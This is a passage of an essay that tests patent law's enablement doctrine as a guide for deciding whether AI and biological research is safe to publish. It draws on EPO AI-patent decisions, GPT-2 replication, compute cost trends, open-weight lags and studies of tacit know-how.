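European appeal boards have also refused AI patents for explaining too little. The first leading case, the EPO's *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020), concerned a method of estimating how much blood the heart pumps. The method used a neural network to convert blood pressure measured away from the heart into the equivalent pressure in the aorta, the main artery. The application called for training data covering patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, but it did not specify which data would be suitable or include an example of a data set that worked. The board held that a skilled person could not repeat the training and therefore could not carry out the invention.

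The decision is weaker than its reputation suggests. The examiners had refused the application only for lack of an inventive step, and the appeal board added the objection about data (Hagel, *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*). The applicant never replied to that objection, so the board heard no argument against it.

The patent owner defended the patent in the EPO case *T 1669/21* (2024). The patent claimed a way of calculating wear in the heat-resistant lining of steelworks vessels, using a model built from many kinds of data. The claim listed broad categories such as material properties and "metallurgical parameters", but the patent did not specify which measurements to use, what type of model to build or where to get the training data.

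The owner argued that none of this mattered any more, because machine learning had advanced so quickly that the way to build a suitable model was now common knowledge. Training would automatically give little weight to irrelevant measurements, and a steelworks could collect the data during normal operation.

The board replied that training can discount a useless measurement but can't supply a missing one that matters. It added that steelworks try to keep conditions constant, so their ordinary data contain little variation, and a model trained on them might learn accidental patterns. The patent had no worked example, so there was no evidence that the method succeeded at all. The board thought the patent offered little more than the idea of connecting inputs to outputs through a "black box" and an assumption that this would succeed.

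In the EPO's *T 0048/24* (2025), by contrast, the invention probably worked. Ebara had patented a device that used images of an incinerator's waste pit to estimate what the waste consisted of. During the appeal, Ebara submitted a detailed example in which a trained model sorted waste into three classes by how much heat it would give off. The board accepted that this showed one way to carry out the invention. But the details were not in the patent, and the claim covered any data from an image and any value that represented the waste, including a flammability score accurate to 1%. The board revoked the patent because readers would have had to try combinations of data and models with no guidance about where to start.

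These decisions are poor evidence that a similarly vague paper would be safe to publish. Ebara's patent, like Amgen's, failed largely because its claim was broad. The board did not have to decide whether readers could have built the simple three-class sorter from the patent and their own knowledge. If they could have, the patent would count as enabling under the test for misuse, even though it was invalid.

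None of the three patents came with a trained model, either. If the blood-pressure application had included the weights of a working network and a note on how to run it, a reader could have converted the pressure readings without any training data. It is unclear whether the board would have accepted this, because it objected specifically that readers could not repeat the training. But a reviewer who applied that reasoning to a hazardous model would wrongly conclude that the release was not enabling because it omitted the training data, even though anyone could use the model.

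### Should inventors deposit models or data?

Inventors can deposit a bacterium in a culture collection when a written description isn't enough, and a similar archive could hold AI systems. In a 2020 issues paper, WIPO asked whether a deposit system for algorithms, like the one for micro-organisms, would be useful. It also asked how inventors should treat training data in their patent applications.

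If the inventor deposited the weights of the blood-pressure network, readers could run it on patients like those in the training set and could perhaps adapt it for others. Readers who had the training data could train their own network, find out which measurements mattered and check the inventor's results, so depositing the data would do more to satisfy an examiner who wants the public to learn something. But the data would be medical records, which an inventor may have no right to deposit.

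Many patent specialists see no need for any of this. *Shedding light on the black box*, a sponsored article by Ortlieb, Kampmann and Maidl, lawyers at the firm Maiwald, reviews six European decisions against AI patent applications and concludes that AI has brought no new rules, only "particularly spectacular" ways of breaking the old ones. They argue that an application can leave out the model's design, training data or settings wherever a skilled person would choose something suitable anyway, and has to give guidance only where that person would otherwise go wrong or get stuck.

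Ortlieb and his colleagues cite a Google patent application for training a small model to imitate a large one. The application did not indicate which designs suited which large models, how to make the imitation more faithful or how accurate it was likely to be. The appeal board refused it, and they see nothing new in the board's reasoning.

The appeal board in Ebara's case took the same view of the law. It found no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields, and refused to turn the two earlier decisions into a checklist. It added that a clear account of the inputs and outputs might sometimes be enough for a skilled person to work out what kind of model to train. The EPO's guidelines for examiners generally don't require applicants to disclose the training data set itself, but applicants must disclose any characteristics of the data that the invention depends on, unless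 a skilled person could work them out.

This seems right for patents. All the applicants in these cases could have avoided the objection by writing more, and an archive of models would be an expensive way to make up for bad drafting. But the argument is about whether the *text* teaches enough, so it doesn't help with a release that consists mainly of weights. The deposit cases are more useful for such a release, because they show how patent law treats a thing that supplies what the text cannot supply.

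### Whether "use" already covers weights

US law requires a patent specification to enable readers to make *and* use the invention. Released weights let people use a model without teaching them to make one, so a reviewer who read the requirement literally would have to call the release non-enabling.

A defender of the borrowed test can reply that this reading is too literal. Enablement has never required readers to understand why an invention works, and people can use a model they don't understand just as they can use a drug whose mechanism nobody knows. The "make" requirement isn't much of an obstacle either, because copying a file makes another working copy, just as growing Argoudelis's culture made more of the bacterium. The Enlarged Board likewise counted buying more of a polymer as reproducing it. On this view, the patent test already gives the right result for weights, and premise 4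 needs no amendment.

The reply works for the simplest cases, where a model can do something harmful as soon as someone loads it, because releasing such a model enables the harm on any sensible reading of "use". Reviewers would still do better to ask explicitly whether a release lets the likely misuser make the hazardous capability *or* use it. The "or" shouldn't cover people who can make something but don't know how to use it, as might have been the case for readers of Hafner's German patent. Making matters because it is one way, like downloading, for a misuser to get something they can use.

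Even with that change, the test gives reviewers no method for examining weights. A patent examiner reads a specification and judges whether it describes the invention well enough. A weights file contains no description of what the model can do, and the developer may not know either. The Enlarged Board held that when a product goes on sale, every property that skilled people could analyse becomes public, even if nobody ever analyses it. The same approach to a model would count every harmful ability that a user could bring out, including ones that nobody has noticed yet and that a closer reading of the accompanying paper will not reveal.

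The enablement test is harder to apply when a model can be adapted after release. A developer might remove hazardous material from the training data, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and then report truthfully that the released model does nothing harmful. The "use" part of enablement would allow its release if applied only to the model as released. But if a misuser could restore the missing ability for a few hundred dollars, the release enables that person almost as much as if the developer had left it in.

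Weights need a separate rule, under which a release enables whatever the likely misuser could get the model to do, either as released or after adapting it with the skill, money and time they have. Patent law still helps in judging how much adaptation a misuser could manage, because that is a question about undue experimentation. The Wands factors apply to it fairly naturally, except that the misuser starts from a working model instead of a text. Following a standard recipe is routine even if it takes a week, but adaptation that needs a new research idea may be beyond a novice, though not a well-funded team.

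To apply the rule, reviewers have to run the model and try to adapt it with roughly the budget of the misuser they have in mind. Success shows that the model enables the misuse, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because someone else may find a better method next year, when the developer can no longer withdraw the file.

Premise 4 is more plausible when the developer keeps the weights and publishes only a paper. The weights are then like a bacterial strain that the inventor never deposited, because readers need them but can't get them. The ordinary test works well here, since it depends on whether a reader could supply what is missing without undue experimentation. For a very large model, that depends mainly on whether the reader can afford the training.

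## Compute, cost and the date of the test

Patent courts rarely ask whether a reader could afford to carry out an invention. They assume the skilled person has whatever equipment is normal in the field, so a patent on a chip-making step can be enabling even if the step needs a factory that costs billions of dollars. Cost matters only as one sign of how much experimentation the reader would have to do.

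In *United States v. Telectronics* (1988), decided the same year as *Wands*, the Federal Circuit held that the cost and length of a study did not, on their own, make the experimentation undue. The patent covered a device that passes a small electric current through broken bone to help it heal, and it explained how to do this with stainless-steel electrodes. A reader who wanted to use another metal would have needed a study costing about $50,000 and lasting six to twelve months.

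Ignoring cost is reasonable for patents, because the public gets its side of the bargain if anybody in the industry can use the invention once the patent expires. It works badly for judging who could misuse a paper. Suppose a paper gives every detail needed to train a model that finds software flaws, and the training costs $100 million. A court would find the paper enabling, since it leaves nothing to discover, but only some large companies and governments could afford the training.

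Small gaps in a paper also matter more when each attempt is expensive. In *Wands*, screening one more cell line was fairly cheap. If a reader can find a missing setting only by training the full model ten times, the gap turns a $1 million project into a $10 million one. Developers usually avoid this by testing settings on smaller models first, so omitting a detail protects the public most when its effects appear only at full size.

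### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released the smallest version, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news articles. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase that Shevlane and Dafoe trace to computer security. OpenAI also withheld the training data and the code for assembling it, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

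Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Some researchers had objected from the start. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, set out to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. In August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement, they released their own model of the same size. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues reported that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, and kept most of its settings. For data, they followed OpenAI's general method of collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

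OpenAI gave few details in its paper of how it had cleaned the data and did not answer the students' requests for clarification, so they chose their own filters. Their model still predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the test sets. Google supplied the compute for the training, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, the same as the study in *Telectronics*.

### Did the paper enable the model?

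The Wands factors suggest that it did. The capability to test is one language model that writes about as well as the full GPT-2.

The amount of experimentation was modest. The students had to write data filters and get a large training run to work, but they hardly needed to search for settings. Much of the remaining trouble was with the equipment. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of a separate attempt, describes the documentation for Google's AI chips as a sprawling mess. Patent law would treat working through such problems as ordinary work for somebody in the field.

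OpenAI gave good guidance on the model's design, its size and the source of its data, but poor guidance on cleaning the data. It also gave working examples, including test results for the full model, samples of its output, and the smaller versions that anyone could download and inspect. By August the largest of these versions had about half as many weights as the full model.

The nature of the invention also made GPT-2 easier to reproduce, because it was software and readers had nothing physical to make. The prior art already included the basic design, which Google researchers had published in 2017, and a smaller predecessor from OpenAI. Free tools could extract text from web pages and pick out the pages in English.

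The ordinary level of skill in the field was probably higher than the students' own, at least in language modelling, although two Brown professors co-wrote the post. Results were also fairly predictable, since OpenAI had trained the same design at four sizes and found that the larger models did better, and the students got a similar model from differently filtered data. The last factor, breadth, is no obstacle when a misuser needs only one working model.

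OpenAI withheld the weights of a model that its paper had enabled others to make. If it had applied patent law's enablement test, it would have had to withhold much of the paper too, or accept that withholding the weights kept the model only from people who lacked the skill or money to train one.

Gokaslan and colleagues concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2". That seems right about the skill required, but replication also cost $50,000. A government propaganda office could easily have spent that much, but someone who wanted fake reviews for a restaurant probably would not have. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model kept it from that person until the students released theirs. After that, anyone could download the result without spending the $50,000.

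### The filing-date rule

US courts judge enablement as of the application's filing date. In *In re Glass* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held that later publications cannot make up for a specification that was insufficient at filing. Otherwise an applicant could claim something that nobody yet knew how to make and wait for others to work it out.

This rule weakens the students' success as evidence that the February GPT-2 paper was enabling. Grover appeared after GPT-2, so a patent lawyer could object that the students showed only what readers could do by August, using Grover's code and settings. The February paper was probably enabling anyway, since OpenAI had published many of the settings for GPT-2's predecessor in 2018.

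A reviewer worried about misuse has no reason to ignore Grover, since a misuser who read OpenAI's paper in August could also use Grover. How quickly a paper enables more people depends mostly on how fast compute gets cheaper and how soon others release models.

### How quickly the cost falls

The best current figures are for the cost of using AI models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

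The price falls fastest for a newly reached score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers are not exact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies are selling at a loss, which would exaggerate the improvement in the technology. The subsidised price still matters here, because a misuser pays that price for as long as the subsidy lasts.

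These figures apply to hazards that someone can produce with an existing model, for example by having an agent carry out an attack described in a paper. They don't show how quickly the cost of training a model falls.

Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who put the cost of OpenAI's original GPT-2 training run at about $43,000. By January 2026 Karpathy could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests in about three hours, for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

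Karpathy's figure comes from only one small model. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements in training help large runs much more than small ones. The cost of training a large model may therefore fall faster than Karpathy's figure suggests. At the high end, the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that better algorithms alone make a given capability about 60 times cheaper to reach each year, although a commenter thinks this is too high.

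If a cost C falls by a factor of r every year, it reaches a budget B after ln(C/B) / ln(r) years. A training run that costs $10 million when the paper appears has to become 100 times cheaper before a criminal group with $100,000 can afford it, and 10,000 times cheaper before an individual with $1,000 can.

| What becomes cheaper | Fall per year | Time to fall 100-fold | Time to fall 10,000-fold |
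|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from the GPT-2 figures | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 10.1 years |
| Training, high estimate | 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| Using a model, low estimate | 3.2-fold | 3.9 years | 7.9 years |
| Using a model, Roodman and Bye's average | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |

Suppose reviewers want to know whether the group could afford the training within three years. By the high estimate it could after about thirteen months, and by the GPT-2 figures only after five years. The answer depends almost entirely on which rate the reviewers believe, and the evidence doesn't settle that. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye's results show that the rate changes, so their average is probably too slow for a brand-new capability and too fast for an old one.

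### Waiting for somebody else to release the weights

A misuser may not have to pay for training at all if another developer releases a model with the same abilities.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones in general ability. For each major open-weight model, he found the first public closed model that had scored at least as well on a combined index and counted the days between the two releases. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. For the best American one, Amazon Ergo, the lag was 177 days.

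The gap in cybersecurity seems somewhat longer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October, though they caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

Some smaller open-weight models run on an ordinary gaming computer. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best of these a year or less behind frontier models.

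If these gaps hold, a capability that costs $10 million to train today could be within an individual's budget in about a year, whereas the GPT-2 training figures suggest ten years. So for a hazard that comes with general ability, reviewers will usually learn more from the open-weight gap than from the price of compute.

The gap is less useful in other cases. It is based on benchmark scores, and an open-weight model with the same overall score may still be worse at the specific capability reviewers fear. A paper may also describe a specialised model that nobody else has reason to build and release, so anyone who wanted to misuse the work would have to pay for the training. Raschka also counted only public models, so if a company describes a result from a model it has not released, the wait for an open equivalent may exceed his figures by months.

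The gap also depends on decisions that companies and governments could reverse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which put the gap at about 4.4 months on long tasks, reports that US policymakers had recently debated banning open weights and decided against it. A ban in the United States or China might lengthen the gap considerably.

### A budget and a forward date

Reviewers should set a budget for each likely misuser that covers failed attempts as well as the successful one. They also need to choose a future cutoff date, which patent law does not provide. They should then ask whether the misuser could make or use the hazardous capability within that budget at any time before the cutoff, given the prices and public models the reviewers expect by then.

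A date too close to publication would let through papers that become dangerous a few months later, when nobody can withdraw them. But a very distant date would catch almost everything, including papers that by then no longer add to what misusers can do. Anybody can now train a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, but OpenAI's 2019 paper would be little help to someone trying to do harm, because far better models are free to download. A paper is most dangerous in the period when a misuser can afford to use it but has no equally good alternative. The date should be late enough to include the start of that period. This may mean looking only a year or two ahead for general AI capabilities, and perhaps five years for specialised ones that somebody would have to train.

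Forecasts of this kind are often badly wrong. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend in one popular index and found that the open-weight gap would close completely on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, using a related index. Dborin himself had been sceptical of the trend. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average gap was nearly flat at just under five months, which implied a quite different forecast for the same date.

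Restricting a paper because of what it might enable later also has a political drawback. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when it announced GPT-2, looked back five years later in a piece that Willison (2024) quotes. He had come to think that using imagined future risks to justify present policy is a serious problem. He was writing about government regulation of large models, and warned that "policy is a ratchet" because governments rarely give back power. His warning applies to a publication rule too, since reviewers who get a forecast wrong may be slow to admit it.

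Reviewers could partly solve this problem by making each restriction expire on the forward date unless they can justify renewing it. They should also calculate the result twice, assuming first that costs fall quickly and then that they fall slowly. If the paper passes both times, they can clear it with some confidence. If it fails only when costs fall quickly, the decision should depend on how much harm a single success could do.

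## Tacit know-how

A reader with enough money and compute can still fail to make a published method work, because some of what its inventors know isn't written down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the example of cycling. Most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they keep their balance, and some have an entirely wrong idea of it. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi described such knowledge as "things that we know but cannot tell". A teacher can pass such a skill on, but the pupil has to learn by practising what the instructions leave out.

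The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge more broadly, as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on in person but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in words, formulae or diagrams. Nobody can write down a sense of balance, but authors also leave out details because they forget them, want to keep them from rivals or don't realise that they matter. This distinction is important for anyone reviewing a hazardous paper, because somebody else can write down the omitted details later.

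### Twelve laboratories and a laser

Collins's best-known study, *The TEA Set* (1974), followed the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists and later visited five laboratories in North America, including the one that had invented the laser. The equipment was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

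None of the scientists Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who used to work there. Four of the twelve links he mapped between laboratories involved a person moving for a long period.

Some of the gaps in the articles were deliberate. A scientist at the inventing laboratory said that an article contained enough to prove the result but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which withheld much from those who did not know what to ask.

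Other gaps existed because nobody understood the laser very well. One group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed. A scientist from the inventing laboratory realised from long experience that another group's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant. The experts were also wrong about what was difficult. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found this impossible and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another group's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly into shape, and an American group's worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

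Some of the scientists in 1971 thought the early articles were more misleading than helpful, but Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the journals had contained very good information and that people who relied on it still failed.

A patent court could easily have found those articles enabling. The device was cheap, its parts were mostly ordinary, and US law presumes that a publication enables what it describes. Real skilled readers did much worse than that presumption implies. Their failure does not prove that the articles were inadequate, because scientists who can telephone an expert have little reason to spend a year working alone. Collins also accepted that somebody might reinvent the laser without help. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

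Two Canadian firms bought patent rights to versions of the laser. The inventors also gave them engineers' drawings and continuing advice, presumably because the patents alone would not have been enough to start production.

### What nanotechnology researchers found in patents

The firms' experience seems to be fairly common. Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, surveyed nanotechnology researchers. She wrote to 1,078 of them in October 2010 and used replies from 211, about 20%. Three quarters of the respondents worked in universities.

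Of the 211 nanotechnology researchers Ouellette surveyed, 64% had read at least part of someone else's patent for their research. Of those readers, 70% had been looking for technical information, and 60% of that group found something useful. But only 38% of the patent readers said that they or another nanotechnology researcher could recreate the invention without additional information, and several of those who said so added that it was true only sometimes.

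The comments suggest two explanations. Some researchers found that the patents lacked the "subtle tricks and procedures" that make an invention work, which is close to what Collins found. Others thought the patent owners had left details out on purpose. Ouellette also examined some carbon nanotube patents. They contained useful details missing from the scientific literature but omitted others that a reader would need to repeat the work without significant effort.

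The 38% doesn't measure how many patents meet the legal test, because Ouellette asked about recreating the invention without additional information, while patent law lets the skilled person consult textbooks and run a reasonable number of trials. Many respondents had also never tried to reproduce a patent, so they were giving only an impression. Industrial researchers were more likely than others to think patents were reproducible. One trusted patents more than papers, saying that academics "purposely remove essential steps" to stay ahead of rivals.

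Even so, the survey casts doubt on using the patent system's decisions as evidence of what readers can do. Examiners read applications but do not repeat the experiments. If most of the surveyed patents really did give too little detail for a competent reader, either the legal test is too lenient or the patent office applies it too leniently. A publication rule that judged enablement the same way would overstate how many papers enable a misuser.

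### Patents on results that did not hold up

The leniency may be part of the doctrine itself. In *Patent Law's Reproducibility Paradox*, Sherkow (2017) argued that enablement law tolerates and even encourages disclosures that nobody can reproduce. Inventors have strong reasons to file before their rivals do, so they file on little data. Courts judge the specification as of its filing date, and have disagreed about whether later studies can count against it. A drug company that runs a careful follow-up study therefore risks producing evidence against its own patent.

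In *Patents, Promises, and Reproducibility*, Sherkow wrote that the US patent office asks drug inventors only for a "reasonable expectation" of success and rarely requires a working prototype. An application can meet the legal standard with much less evidence than other scientists would need to confirm the result.

His main examples are four drugs that sold very well:

- Prempro, a hormone treatment. A 1991 study found 44% less heart disease among women taking hormones after the menopause, but a large trial in 2002 found 29% more.
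- Xigris, for sepsis. Eli Lilly withdrew it in 2011 after a trial showed that it did not work.
- Plavix, which prevents blood clots. Some patients have genes that stop it from taking full effect.
- Avastin, when doctors used it for breast cancer. Its benefit was small.

According to Sherkow, no court invalidated the patents on the first three for lack of enablement.

These cases mostly involve weak or false results rather than missing know-how. A doctor could follow the instructions for Xigris perfectly without helping the patient. By contrast, the people who tried to build a TEA laser failed even though the laser itself worked. A reviewer of hazardous research has to consider both possibilities, because a paper is of little use to a misuser if its method is impossible to follow or its result is wrong.

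False results may be common in some fields. In 2012 the drug company Amgen reported that it had failed to confirm 89% of the findings in 53 important cancer papers. That figure does not show how many findings were false and how many needed skills that Amgen's scientists lacked. If Collins is right about lasers, Amgen would have had trouble telling the two apart.

### The biosecurity case for publishing

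Some biosecurity researchers have cited the need for tacit know-how to argue against withholding dangerous methods. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2013), in *Dual-Use Research and the Myth of Easy Replication*, concluded that scientific work is inherently hard to repeat and that people without training probably can't do it.

*Restricted science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) gives an example from the J. Craig Venter Institute, whose researchers announced in 2010 that they had made a bacterial cell controlled by synthetic DNA. The researchers' article covered the difficulties of one step in two sentences. In interviews, they said the step had failed for two years and that the scientist responsible for it had wanted to give up. A colleague later did the same step beside her with the same materials. She got 2,000 successes and he got 20, although he thought he was doing exactly what she did.

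Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye took the hundredfold difference as evidence of skill that nobody can write down, which seems right. But 20 might be plenty for a misuser who needs only one success. It is more reassuring that the colleague was a trained scientist sitting next to the expert, because a stranger with only the article might have got none.

Past weapons programmes also suggest that written instructions are not enough without tacit know-how. One Soviet project to make a bacterium resistant to antibiotics took 20 years and involved three institutes. Engel-Glatter, in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, cites research on another part of the Soviet programme that failed to produce a workable weapon despite detailed protocols, expert staff and plenty of money. She also mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, which had modern equipment and members with graduate training but failed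 to make biological weapons.

Much of this evidence concerns the long route from a laboratory result to a weapon, including large-scale production. It is good evidence that a paper is not enough for a reader to build a weapon, but weaker evidence that another laboratory could not repeat the paper's experiment, which is what an enablement test would assess.

Engel-Glatter wrote about two bird-flu papers whose methods a US advisory board had wanted to withhold. She argued that people with little training could not use the methods, and that trained virologists could use textbooks and experience to work out most of what was missing. Withholding the methods would therefore do little to stop either group but would hinder honest scientists.

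Engel-Glatter's argument depends on there being few people who could follow a published method but not reconstruct it. Some of the actors in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" might fit that description. She concedes that leaving the methods out would "significantly delay, but not prevent" a skilled team with enough time and money. A significant delay is useful if the team has a deadline or if defenders can use the time to prepare. She may still be right that leaving them out would not have been justified in that case, but that conclusion requires weighing the delay against the harm to research.

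### How know-how reaches new people

Skilled people can move, and some will work for money. Four of the links in Collins's network involved such moves, and one recruit with the right experience may be more useful to a misuser than any number of articles. This is a reason to worry less about papers, but a group with both a paper and a good recruit might manage what it couldn't with only one of them.

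Security analysts have suggested that countries could gradually lose the ability to build reliable nuclear weapons as the people who tested them retire. Nature's *The trouble with replication* reported that a group of UK researchers believed a "reverse process" was under way in biology, with the necessary know-how becoming easier to get.

Automation may make tacit know-how less of a barrier. Engel-Glatter describes an argument by Christopher Chyba, who compared biotechnology with computing and expected machines to reduce the skill that laboratory work requires. She replied that the machines are expensive and need trained specialists to run them, and that universities have set up central facilities with expert staff to do so. But a customer of such a facility can get the result without acquiring the skill. The staff know who ordered the work and may refuse suspicious requests, so how well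 these facilities protect the public depends on how well the staff check their customers.

AI models may also supply some of the advice that scientists used to get by telephone. They are probably best at supplying know-how that people could have written down but didn't. A builder of a TEA laser in 1971 did not know to ask about the transformer. A model trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments could suggest checking it, if anyone had recorded a similar problem.

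Bodily skill is harder to supply that way. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, single out the embodied knowledge that people need to build or handle equipment. A written answer conveys this knowledge poorly, just as it would poorly convey how to ride a bicycle. Collins's later book on the laser study, *Changing Order*, also reports that nobody succeeded with help from a middleman who had not built the laser himself. An AI model is a middleman of this kind, although it has read far more. That may explain why the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from AI, but the models it used are now old, and a newer one that watches through a camera and corrects the user's technique could do better.

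### AlphaFold 3 without its code

It is less clear how much know-how a reader needs to reproduce a result that is software. The publication of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, was close to a natural experiment. The model is not a weapon, but many skilled people wanted a copy, and for six months they had to work from a description of it.

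*Nature* published DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper on May 8, 2024, with pseudocode but without the code or weights. Outside researchers could use the model only through a website that limited how many predictions they could make and which molecules they could study. After many scientists protested, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so on November 11 and let academics apply for the weights.

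By then other teams had built similar models. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August and reported comparable accuracy for several types of molecule. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on September 9, four months after the paper appeared. On a standard test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, Chai-1 succeeded 77% of the time and AlphaFold 3 76%. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 on November 17, with code and weights that anyone could use, even commercially. DeepMind had released its code only six days earlier, so they must have done most of the work without it.

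Ligo Biosciences, a small start-up that wrote its own version of the model, found several apparent mistakes in the pseudocode, including one in how the model weighted its errors during training. Its programmers worked around them, much as an ordinary chemist was expected to replace the unsuitable solvent in Synthon's recipe.

The paper was almost certainly enabling by patent law's standards. It was also far more useful to its readers than the laser articles had been to theirs, but its readers had advantages that had little to do with the paper. DeepMind had released the weights of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, in 2021, along with the code for running it but not the code for training it. The protein structures for training were in a public database, and some of the teams had specialists and a lot of compute. Some know-how may also have travelled through former colleagues and conferences,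 but nobody has asked the teams whom they spoke to, as Collins did with the laser builders.

The episode also lacks a comparison group of equally skilled teams that had not read the paper. It is good evidence that the paper enabled its readers to succeed, but it does not show how much sooner they succeeded because of it.

### Details missing from AI papers

Important details are missing from AI papers too. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 with a technical report, but not the training code or data. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University then tried to repeat a central part of the work by training an open model with 32 billion weights, rewarding it for correct answers. Their first attempt scored 30% on a mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size.

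*DAPO*, a paper from March 2025, complained that developers were concealing key details of such training, and described several changes that raised the score to 50%. The final change, which added eight points, was to skip questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since it could learn nothing from them. An experienced engineer might mention a trick like this in conversation but leave it out of a report.

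A reviewer who considered only the first attempt might have decided that DeepSeek's report did not enable its readers, but that conclusion would have been wrong within two months. The team that did the difficult part also published its code and data, so later readers could download them instead of rediscovering the technique, whereas a visit to a laser laboratory helped only the visitors.

Code often contains details that the paper omits. *SciCoQA*, a 2026 paper by Tim Baumgärtner and Iryna Gurevych, collected mismatches between scientific papers and their published code, partly from complaints that users had posted. OpenAI's GPT-5 detected fewer than half of the real mismatches, and the models in the study had particular trouble when the paper left something out. For a reviewer, this means that releasing the code can add information even when the paper appears complete. A reader who follows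 such a paper exactly may also build something slightly different from what its authors built.

Some software work still depends on experience that published material doesn't convey. Training a very large model involves keeping thousands of processors working together for weeks and judging from early signs whether a run is going wrong. Few people have done it, and companies pay heavily to recruit them. The need for know-how probably protects the public more in training at the largest scale than in ordinary programming, at least until AI agents can do that training too.

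### Where the test overstates the hazard and where it understates it

For laboratory work, the enablement test is likely to overstate the hazard. Patent law assumes that the reader has the ordinary skills of the field, including manual skills, which many misusers lack. Reviewers can correct for this by describing the likely misuser accurately. Know-how specific to one experiment is harder to correct for, because neither the text nor a description of the reader shows that it is missing.

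Reviewers would have to look beyond the draft for tacit know-how. They could ask whether anyone outside the original group has made the method work, and whether they needed a visit or a phone call to do it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye recommend interviewing the scientists and technicians who did the bench work, visiting the laboratory, and including a reviewer who has handled the organism in question. This would be better than judging the draft alone, but the draft's authors would have a reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Detailed interview notes might also contain the know-how the draft leaves out, so reviewers would need to guard them more carefully than the draft.

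For software, the greater danger is that the test understates the hazard. Reviewers apply it to one reader at a time, so they might correctly decide that an untrained fraudster could not build a model from a paper, but overlook that the fraudster could use a model someone else had built and released. If Chai-1 had been a tool for fraud, one capable team's decision to release it would have let everybody else use it. Reviewers should therefore ask whether any competent group, including an honest one, is likely to rebuild the result and publish it before the forward date. If so, they should assess the least skilled misuser as though that person already had the finished program.

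This correction would restrict many papers if reviewers applied it carelessly, because somebody will eventually rebuild almost anything useful. It matters most for results that honest researchers also want, such as AlphaFold 3. A university team with a large grant is less likely to rebuild a method that is useful only for fraud, although criminals can sell software to each other.

Some papers involve both software and laboratory work, such as one that describes software for designing molecules that somebody then has to make. Reviewers should assess the design and production steps separately. They can assume that the software will spread quickly once one team has rebuilt it, but someone who downloads it to cause harm may still not know how to make the molecules it designs.

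## Results announced without the method

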